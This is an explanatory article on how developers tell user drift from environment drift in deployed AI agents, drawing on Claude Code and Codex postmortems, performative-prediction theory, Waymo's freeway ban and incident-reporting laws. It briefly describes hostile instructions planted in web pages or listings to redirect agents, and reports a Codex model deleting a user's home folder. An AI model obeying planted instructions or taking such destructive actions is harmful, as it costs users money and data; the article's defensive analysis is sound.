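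The method also works better for common errors than for very rare ones. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would have only about a one in ten chance of including a deposit to a fraudster, so people would have almost no examples to correct the model with. For such harms, people should probably check every task the model flags, about 100 a day for the assistant, plus a random sample of the rest.

An alarm from this method means average harm has increased, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the experiment, the questions had become harder, which resembles user drift. Environment drift or a system change could trigger the same alarm.

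### What nobody has proved for live agents

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds however the data changes from step to step, as long as the tasks within each step are independent random draws. The tasks people label must also come from the same mix as the tasks the model labels. If people check only tasks that users complained about, the correction will be wrong.

Agents' tasks are often not independent. One user may retry a failed payment five times, and one fraudulent listing may deceive many tenants. If bad deposits always came in groups of five, the developer would need almost 1.2 million tasks instead of 235,000, because there would be only a fifth as many separate events to count. Counting incidents instead of tasks would remove some of this dependence.

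Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that each interaction can depend on the whole history before it, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops and developers update models. Xie proposes monitoring for changes in how the system behaves given that history. The article is a research agenda and doesn't prove that any particular alarm stays within its stated false-alarm rate under these conditions.

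The labelling model may also drift. Zhang and colleagues' method can correct for this as long as people keep labelling new tasks, because the human labels reveal the model's current mistakes. Many developers instead treat a strong model's scores as the truth. For them, Li applies an anytime-valid test to a fixed reference set that people have labelled and the current model regularly rescores. This set is like the one for checking request classifiers.

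This check also takes a fair amount of data. Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another that gave slightly higher scores. With 50 fixed items and one rescoring for every 20 new tasks, the check detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs. With 200 items and one rescoring for every five tasks, it detected the switch in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 tasks.

Li proves a limit on how often the method will report a change in the labelling model when there was none. The limit was 10% in these experiments. There is no such limit on how often the method will miss a real change in the labelling model. When the labelling model became much harsher and the check used the smaller set, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. If the labelling model and the product change at about the same time, the method is designed to report only the change in the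 labelling model, because the scores that suggest a worse product are no longer trustworthy.

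## How well have developers of real agents identified the cause of a change?

Developers have been better at tracing problems to their own releases than to changes in users or websites. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes of its own. But it could only suggest possible reasons why Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew longer and why potentially harmful conversations with the Claude chatbot seemed to become more common.

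### Claude Code's longest turns

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code's turns last. A turn starts when Claude Code begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn still took about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable.

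Anthropic's main evidence about the cause is that the turns lengthened smoothly. If more capable models alone were responsible, the length should have jumped with each model release. Anthropic therefore suggests that harder tasks, product improvements and experienced users' growing trust in the agent may also have contributed.

The smooth curve is reasonable evidence against new models as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out system changes. Many small product improvements, or a new model that users adopted over several weeks, would also produce a smooth curve. The threshold depends on very few turns, so a small group of new users with very long tasks could have raised it while everyone else worked as before.

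The stable median is also hard to interpret. Anthropic points out that a better model may finish the same work faster, while harder tasks take longer. If both happened, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The threshold fell somewhat from mid-January, and Anthropic suggests two reasons to do with users. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The doubling could have lowered the threshold even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose the new users brought as many turns as the existing users but no very long ones. The longest 1 in 1,000 of all turns would then be the longest 1 in 500 of the existing users' turns, so the threshold would drop to the 99.8th percentile of the existing users' turns. Tracking only accounts that were already active in December would test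 this explanation.

The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as a dip during the doubling, then a rebound when Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6. The smoothness argument depends on there being no such jump at a release, though a single match in dates is weak evidence.

Anthropic has more direct evidence that experience changes what users delegate. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, so they seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with looser supervision. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been keen to delegate from the start, which could explain some of the difference.

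Anthropic doesn't include a change in the environment among its explanations, although it mentions in a footnote that the time a turn takes depends partly on the user's computing environment. If a company's automated tests became slower, Claude Code would wait longer for results, so its turns would lengthen even if the user, the task and the model stayed the same.

Anthropic knows even less about agents that other companies build on its models. It has no reliable way to link their separate requests into sessions, so it analysed nearly a million tool calls one at a time. It could identify a call to place a financial trade, but couldn't tell what the agent had done before it or whether the trade was real. A model supplier in this position can't measure how long such an agent works, let alone explain why that has changed.

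### Three system changes that looked like a general decline

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, attributes the complaints to these changes:

| Change | In effect | Who was exposed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default thinking effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default | The agent seemed less intelligent |
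| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | People who resumed a session after more than an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| Word limits added to the prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Users of the models Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Code quality fell |

Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use initially reproduced the problems.

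The tests failed to prevent each problem for a different reason. They showed that medium effort made the agent slightly less capable, but Anthropic misjudged how much this mattered to users. It thought the loss was worth the shorter waiting times, because high effort had sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users' complaints led Anthropic to restore the old setting.

The deletion bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning, so the model has its reasons for earlier steps. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the deletion kept happening, and the agent became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug got through human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated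 experiments made it harder to reproduce. One hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, and it credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples.

The word limits restricted the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 in its final response. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of testing. During the investigation, it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop of this size is easy to miss because, near a success rate of 80%, the formula for comparing two periods requires about 2,900 runs in each to detect a fall of three points.

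Removing one line while keeping the tasks fixed gives strong evidence about that line's effect. From the start, Anthropic could also compare Claude Code users with customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code's software. Those customers were unaffected, which suggested that the cause was in the software rather than the models.

It is less clear how much of the trouble these changes caused. None of the three was in effect from April 11 to April 15, so if they caused most of it, sessions started on those days should have gone better. Before April 16, people who chose their own effort setting and never left a session idle should have noticed no decline. The postmortem reports neither comparison and doesn't estimate how many complaints each change caused. It is therefore good evidence that the faults were real and harmful, but weaker evidence that users' tasks and environments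 played no part.

Users' habits also affected how much harm the deletion bug did. Simon Willison, commenting on the postmortem, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time in such old sessions than in new ones. If more people had started to leave sessions open overnight, failures would have risen further even without another release.

An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, found some of the same symptoms in traces. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing it first and was reasoning less deeply. Traces like these are better evidence than a general impression that the agent has become worse, because other people can check when the behaviour changed.

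### A search that missed a cause

OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, although its own use of Codex and its main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all employees to the public setup, removed more than 60 internal switches that turned features on or off, and tested different hardware, prompts and versions of the program.

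The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools, and a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Tibo adds that new features such as compaction had encouraged some of these changes in behaviour, so changes in use were hard to separate from changes to the system.

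The search also missed a system change that looked like a fault in users' own computers. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch explains that a release on October 1, 2025 removed settings that tell programs where to find shared software libraries. On some computers, programs that Codex started then fell back on much slower libraries without warning. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The settings disappeared only inside Codex, so users who checked them in their own terminal would find them intact.

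OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, after johnzfitch reported it. The fault depended on how a user's computer was set up, which is probably why tests on OpenAI's own infrastructure didn't reveal it. Failing to find a large cause is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, at least for users whose setups the developer hasn't tested.

### A rise in potentially harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with the Claude chatbot, not with agents. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, which a conversation has if it could leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit the user's values. One example is a user who repeatedly asks Claude to write romantic messages and appears to send them unchanged.

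Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They classified more than 500,000 from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They used the same classifier for every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise.

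Sharma and colleagues first considered whether the trend came from a change in the topics people brought. The topics with the highest rates did become more common, but the rates within those topics also rose, so the researchers conclude that the change in topics can't explain the whole trend. The rise within each topic could still come from different users or requests.

Signs that users were vulnerable also became more common. The researchers couldn't tell whether users were having more difficulties, had become more willing to mention them, or were a different group from those who had rated conversations before. They considered a general rise in difficulties unlikely.

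A better model could even have caused part of the rise by giving people fewer other reasons to leave ratings. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a new model halves the complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the measured share with disempowerment potential rises from 4% to 5% even though the number is still 40. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility but can't measure it.

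The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it happened over several months, so they argue that the release alone can't explain it. They think several causes probably contributed.

This argument resembles the one about Claude Code's longest turns, and the April complaints show a weakness in both. Three changes with exact dates looked like a vague decline because they reached different users at different times, so several sudden causes can produce a gradual change in the total. Separate curves for each group of users that a release could have affected would be more informative than a single curve for the total.

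Complaints would have been a poor way to detect this trend. Conversations with disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average, so a developer who monitored only satisfaction might have thought the product was improving.

### How one change causes another

The causes in these cases are hard to separate partly because users, websites and developers react to one another. If the travel assistant gets better at comparing rental flats, users may trust it with larger deposits. Fraudsters may then write listings aimed at agents, and rental sites may start blocking automated visitors. If the developer adds a check on payments to new recipients, fraudsters may move to a competitor's assistant, which lowers the developer's count of fraud without reducing fraud overall. An outside event such as the airline strike can also change requests and the environment at the same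 time.

*Performative prediction* is the formal theory of models that change the data they later encounter. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's average loss in use is then

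PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model appears twice because it affects both how each case turns out and which cases arise. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that D is the same whichever model the developer uses.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, separate these two effects. If φ is the old version and θ the new one, their formula gives the change in the average loss as

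[Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Risk(φ, D(φ))] + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of the new version on the old cases, and the term after it is the effect of the cases that the new version brings about.

Suppose the old travel assistant makes harmful errors in 1.8% of tasks, and a new version makes them in only 1.2% of the same tasks. Users notice the improvement and begin to hand over larger payments, which raises the new version's overall error rate to 2.4%. The direct effect of the release is −0.6 percentage points and the effect of the changed requests is +1.2, so the overall rate rises by 0.6 points. The release therefore led to more harm per task, even though the new version is safer on the same tasks, because its better performance prompted users to make riskier requests.

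Developers often respond to drift by retraining on recent data, but the retrained model can change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, it may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise, so repeated retraining switches the prediction back and forth between 1 and 0 forever.

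A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. An agent could have the same problem. If users learn that the travel assistant fails at trips with several stops and no longer request them, its error rate stays low, its mix of requests stays steady, and the logs contain no sign that it still can't plan such trips.

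The theory can't identify the cause of an agent's failures on its own. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that it covers only how using a model changes the data, not other causes of drift. Its basic form also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data distribution, but the travel assistant will receive different requests in July and December whichever version is running.

A developer can measure the direct effect of a release by replaying old requests with both versions. To measure its effect on what users ask for, the developer would have to assign whole accounts to one version or the other for several weeks and compare their owners' requests. If people with the new version begin to request larger deposits and the others don't, the release has caused user drift. Sending a random share of requests to a frozen agent won't reveal this drift, because that design deliberately gives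 both versions the same mix of requests. Assigning whole accounts would still miss the effects of new customers attracted by the assistant's reputation and of websites that react to all of the developer's agents at once.

### What set off the change, and how it led to harm

When causes interact, it helps to separate the *trigger*, the change that set off the trouble, from the *route*, the steps by which it led to harm. Google's standard incident report similarly records a trigger and a root cause. Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented case in which news of a newly discovered Shakespeare sonnet sends many more people than usual to a search service. They search for a word that appears in none of the known works, which exposes an old bug and brings the service down. The trigger was a change in what users asked for, and the route ran through the old bug.

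Changes to the system itself often trigger outages in ordinary software. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of outages between 2010 and 2017, attributes 37% to releases of new programs and 31% to new configurations. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9% and changes at service providers 5%. These proportions may not hold for agents, which depend more on other companies' websites, but they are a good reason to check the release log first.

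The route is usually easier to find than the trigger, because much of it is in the traces. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux explained that this happened most often when users gave Codex full access without its usual protections. The model tried to point the setting for the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This explains the route but doesn't establish what triggered the reports, which could have been the new model, more users choosing full access, or both.

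Some influences on users leave no trace in an agent's logs. For example, a user may ask for a riskier task because a friend praised the assistant. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which a model affects people only through its predictions, so once the prediction is known, it makes no difference which model produced it. The equivalent for an agent would be an effect that passes entirely through recorded actions, such as a failed payment that makes the user try again.

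Developers can still identify a trigger through monitoring when the change has a date and reaches only some users or sites, as in April. Identifying the trigger is much harder when changes lead to further changes over months. Suppose a March release makes the travel assistant better at handling rentals, users send more deposits in April, fraudulent listings multiply in May, and losses rise in June. The developer can reconstruct how the money was lost by counting the deposits, the suspicious listings and the payments made without confirmation. To learn whether the March release set off the later changes, the developer would need to have kept some accounts on the old version since March.

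## Why do the two changes call for different safety responses?

A developer often has to respond to a rise in harm before knowing the cause. It still needs to find the cause, because user drift and environment drift undermine different parts of the argument that the agent is safe.

Suppose the travel assistant's developer released it because it made harmful errors in 1.8% of test tasks, below a limit of 2%. The developer assumed that the test tasks represented real use and that the agent would behave in the world as it did in the tests. User drift can make the test tasks unrepresentative, while environment drift can change how the agent behaves even on the same tasks.

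The expected harm per task is

Σₖ *w*ₖ *r*ₖ *c*ₖ

where *w*ₖ and *r*ₖ are again the share and error rate of task kind *k*, and *c*ₖ is the average cost of such an error. The developer estimates the shares from expected use and the rates from tests. User drift changes the shares, and environment drift changes the rates. Either can change the costs, for example if users start paying larger deposits or a hotel site stops giving refunds.

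### What the developer has to test again

After user drift, the old test results may still be correct. When payments' share of the assistant's tasks doubled, for example, the developer could calculate from the old error rates alone that the overall error rate would rise from 1.8% to 2.6%, which is above the limit. The developer needs new tests only for requests that the old ones didn't cover. These include new kinds of request, such as cruises, and familiar kinds whose content has changed, such as much larger payments.

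After environment drift, the developer has to rerun old tasks that use the changed site, because their earlier results are out of date. The developer can find these tasks in the traces. If payments are 20% of tasks and one provider handles a quarter of those payments, a change to that provider's checkout page affects about 5% of tasks. The developer should rerun the affected tasks from start to finish, since an agent that fails at one site may try another that nobody has tested. The tests also have to use the live site or a new copy, because a copy saved before the change would give the old results.

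A system change can affect both the rates and the kinds of request that users bring, but the developer can often reverse it, as Anthropic did with the faulty changes to Claude Code in April 2026. Developers can't reverse a change in their users or in someone else's website.

### New uses and misuse

Most new uses are harmless, and blocking them would inconvenience users without making anyone safer. If users start booking cruises, the developer should write test tasks based on real cruise requests and measure how often the assistant makes harmful errors. Until it has the results, the developer can have the assistant ask for confirmation before each booking and tell users which details to check.

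OpenAI ran an evaluation of this kind in autumn 2025, when it tested how well Codex performed after repeatedly summarising a long conversation, although OpenAI's own features had encouraged some of the change in use. Performance fell, so it would be sensible to advise users to start a new session for each new piece of work.

Misuse requires a different response because better performance can make it worse. If money launderers use the travel assistant, each payment it completes without error helps them. The developer therefore has to test the safeguards by measuring how often the assistant refuses criminal requests and how often it wrongly refuses honest ones.

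Refusals alone can block more honest requests than fraudulent ones. Suppose fraudsters make 100 of every 10,000 deposit requests, and the assistant refuses 90% of theirs and 2% of everyone else's. It then stops 90 fraudulent deposits but also 198 honest ones, so about two thirds of its refusals affect honest users. Reviewing accounts can reduce this problem, because a reviewer can see that one account has sent 30 deposits to the same recipient. The developer could also use access tiers, letting new accounts pay only small deposits and raising the limit once a user has a record of ordinary bookings. A suspended fraudster then couldn't open another account and immediately send large deposits.

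The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) combines several of these measures. It amends the AI Act, partly in response to the widespread use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited companies from offering AI systems intended for this purpose. It also prohibits systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, give refusal training, usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

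The ban on using such a system applies only to people who use it with the intent of making this material. A company's duty depends instead on what its system foreseeably does, which is easier to test than intent. The rule has applied for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

### Repairs and attacks

When a website changes without hostile intent, the developer has to repair the connection between the agent and the site, then rerun the affected tasks until the error rate is acceptable again. Reviewing accounts won't help. When Amazon's endpoint switched from percentages to decimals, for example, the developer could have repaired the connection by converting the values back, and would then have had to check every decision that used them.

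The driverless taxi company Waymo had to restrict its service again after a repair. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 because of problems with construction zones. In June, its federal recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and it later resumed the rides. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

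On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and said they came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. Its cars continue to drive on city streets.

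The DMV restricted where the cars could drive and left passengers' accounts alone. This was a reasonable response to a danger in one part of the environment, but it doesn't show that the environment had drifted. Closures may have become more common, Waymo's cars may have been driving more freeway miles, or a software update may have made them worse at recognising closures. The DMV didn't need to know which before acting, because the cars were still entering construction zones after an attempted repair. Before lifting the restriction, it wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

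If someone has changed a website to attack agents, the developer should do more than repair the agent for that one page, because the attacker can reword the page or move to another site. The developer should isolate the source by blocking the site or letting the agent read it only in sessions without access to payments. The developer should also cut the agent's permissions to limit the damage from attacks that get through. For example, if the travel assistant can pay no more than 300 euros without confirmation, obeying one malicious instruction can cost the user at most 300 euros. The new tests should include many variations of the attack.

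Developers already use some of these measures. The filter in *BrowseSafe++* flags suspicious pages, which is a first step towards isolating them. The payment check in the Travelport demonstration of November 2026 limits an agent to the payment its user approved. Both are general precautions, but after a particular attack a developer could tighten the filter by blocking the flagged sites, or the payment check by lowering the amount users can approve.

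The developer also needs to know whether the user is an attacker or a victim. A fraudster and an honest tenant can upload the same poisoned rental contract. Suspending the fraudster's account protects other people, but suspending the tenant's account punishes the victim and leaves the contract in circulation.

### Why a freeway is easier to close than part of the web

A regulator can tell from a map whether a car is on a freeway, but no such map exists for a software agent's environment. Dangerous pages can be on the same site as harmless ones, and many sites are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. A rental site, for example, may have mostly honest listings and a few fraudulent ones. Hostile instructions are also rare and scattered over many little-known sites, so blocking a whole category of sites would mostly block harmless pages.

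The DMV also has legal authority over every driverless car in California. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that let local officials use virtual boundaries to keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* explains. No official can keep all AI agents out of part of the web. A site's owner can refuse agents only on its own site, as United Airlines did, and a developer can restrict only its own agent.

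The travel assistant's environment differs from a self-driving car's in two ways. Fraudsters adapt their pages to fool agents, whereas road crews don't design closures to fool cars. Users can also add to the assistant's environment by uploading contracts and links, while a car's passenger can choose a destination but can't add a road. Blocking websites therefore doesn't remove all the dangerous parts of the assistant's environment.

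Restricting a system partway through a task causes different problems for a car and an assistant. A car that has to avoid freeways can usually take a slower route. An assistant that loses access to a payment tool may leave the user with a flight and no hotel, so the developer has to decide what happens to partly booked trips.

Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The travel assistant's developer could similarly have a person approve every payment on a repaired site until there is enough evidence that the repair works.

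### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose harmful payments are rising, and the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the cause is users and a 40% chance that it is the environment. Reviewing accounts costs 1 unit and solves the problem if the cause is users. Restricting the payment tool costs 2 and solves the problem if the cause is the environment. If the developer doesn't address the real cause, the harm costs 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works:

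| Response | Cost if the cause is users | Cost if the cause is the environment | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Account review alone | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Tool restriction alone | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The right measure, with the cause known | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

A developer who acts only on the more likely cause would review accounts, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5. Taking both measures costs only 3, even though one of them is unnecessary. Knowing the cause would reduce the expected cost to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so a perfect and immediate diagnosis would save 3 − 1.4 = 1.6, which is the most the developer should spend on one.

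An imperfect diagnosis is worth less. Suppose a replay test identifies the cause correctly 90% of the time, whether that is users or the environment. If the test points to users, the developer can rely on account review alone. If it points to the environment, there is a 14% chance that the cause is users, and keeping both measures has a lower expected cost than dropping the review. The overall expected cost with the test is 2.24, so the test is worth 0.76, less than half as much as a perfect one.

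Delay also adds to the expected loss. Suppose all these losses build up evenly over 30 days and a perfect diagnosis takes 10. If the developer takes both measures immediately and drops the unnecessary one on day 10, the expected loss is about 1.9. If it waits for the diagnosis before taking any measures, the expected loss is about 4.3, which is worse than keeping both measures for all 30 days. So the developer should contain the harm before looking for the cause.

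The calculation leaves out the possibilities that both causes are present, that a system change caused the problem, or that a measure only partly works. Relying on a single measure is riskier in the first two cases. If neither measure works well, the developer may have to pause payments altogether.

Containment can also make the cause harder to find. Restricting a payment tool stops users from generating evidence about it, and suspending accounts changes the mix of requests. The developer should therefore save the current version of the agent, recent traces and copies of the affected pages before acting, or at the same time if the harm is severe. It can then keep running probe tasks on the restricted site and intercept the final payment.

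### Should severity decide the response?

One could object that the cause hardly matters. A tenant loses the same deposit whether a dishonest user or a doctored web page was responsible. A developer can often judge how serious the harm is within hours but may need weeks to find the cause. The DMV restricted Waymo because of the danger to road workers, without publicly establishing why the cars kept entering closures.

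The calculation supports this objection for the immediate response. With the same probabilities and costs of action, taking both measures is best only if the cost of unaddressed harm is above 5. Between about 1.7 and 5, account review alone is best, and below that, doing nothing is best. For very severe harm, such as a threat to someone's life, the developer should stop the relevant function immediately, without first making estimates like these.

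However, severity doesn't tell the developer what to repair or when it can safely lift a restriction. Suppose the cause was a redesigned rental site that replaced the landlord's account number with another, but the developer assumed users were committing fraud and trained the assistant to refuse to send deposits to strangers. Honest tenants would lose a useful service, and the site could still misdirect other payments. If the developer instead restricted the assistant's access to the site and lifted the restriction after a month without incidents, the errors would return unless someone had fixed the underlying problem.

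The incursions resumed after Waymo returned to freeways from its first pause, which is some evidence for this reply. It doesn't prove that Waymo misdiagnosed the problem in the spring, because the company may have identified the cause correctly but repaired it incompletely, or the November closures may have differed from the earlier ones.

### Who can act

The company that knows about a problem may not be the one that can fix it. Three kinds of company are usually involved: the model provider, which supplies the AI model; the deployer, which runs the agent for users; and the tool owner, which controls a website or service the agent uses. In the running example, the travel assistant's developer is the deployer.

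The deployer can usually act fastest. It can review users' accounts, require confirmation for payments, disconnect a tool or pause the agent. It also has the traces, so it can best compare causes. But it can't repair an airline's fare search or remove a fraudulent listing from a rental site. The tool owner can do that and also warn agents' developers before it changes an endpoint.

The model provider can train the model to refuse certain requests or to resist hostile instructions, which helps every company that uses the model. It can also limit or end a deployer's access. But it has a narrower view, and if it can't link a deployer's separate requests into sessions, it may not know whether a suspicious payment came from the user's request or from something on a web page.

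If a fraudulent listing contains instructions for AI agents, the tool owner should remove it, the deployer should block it and limit payments in the meantime, and the model provider should use the example to make its model more resistant to such instructions. If each company waits for another to establish the cause, the listing stays up. The same can happen inside one company if it divides monitoring among teams according to NIST's categories.

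### Do current laws ask for a cause?

The EU's AI Act and the new laws in California and New York require some monitoring or incident reporting, but none of their main provisions specifically requires companies to distinguish user drift from environment drift.

| Provision | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Automatic logs |
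| EU AI Act, Article 72 | August 2, 2026, with the limits explained below | Monitoring throughout the system's lifetime |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2, 2026, with the same limits | Incident reports, investigation and corrective action |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |

The EU articles cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for biometric identification or the administration of justice. A travel assistant would probably not count as one. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk and support monitoring after release. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, suggests using the logs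 to detect drift, which is a sensible reading, though Article 12 doesn't mention drift.

Companies that supply high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months may be too short to diagnose drift, because a developer needs data from the previous December to tell whether a rise this December is seasonal. An event log may also leave out the content of the web pages the agent read, and without it the developer may be unable to determine what changed.

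Article 72 requires these companies to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse the system's interactions with other AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's recitals extend this analysis to "other devices and software". This requirement is the closest the monitoring rules come to addressing environment drift. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, and could use the template to ask companies to track changes in requests separately from changes in tools.

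Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which most of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73, applies from August 2, 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems apply only from December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Until then, the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect.

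Article 73 comes closest to requiring companies to diagnose the cause. A company must report a serious incident once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident (springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). That link can exist whether the trouble began with a user or a website, so establishing it doesn't show which was the source. But the company must then investigate and take corrective action, and it is hard to correct a problem without some idea of the cause.

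The article also protects evidence. According to the text published by Mishcon de Reya, a company must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It isn't clear whether an emergency restriction would count as part of an investigation. The safest course would be to save the old version and notify the authorities promptly. The company needn't finish its diagnosis before reporting, because the European Commission's *Article 73* confirms that it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

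The American laws concern much more extreme events. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of the Californian law, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Even a large wave of stolen deposits would almost certainly fall below these thresholds.

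California requires its reporting system to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items. A developer could mention the cause in the description, but neither law requires it to. New York's 72-hour deadline would often be too short to find the cause. For example, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm a single bug in Claude Code. Both states let developers amend a report when they learn more.

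Both states will also publish yearly summaries of the incidents they review, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. If the reports don't record whether an incident began with a user, a change in the environment or a change to the system, the summaries can't show which of these is becoming more dangerous. A field for the suspected cause, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer in the initial report, would help solve this without delaying the response.
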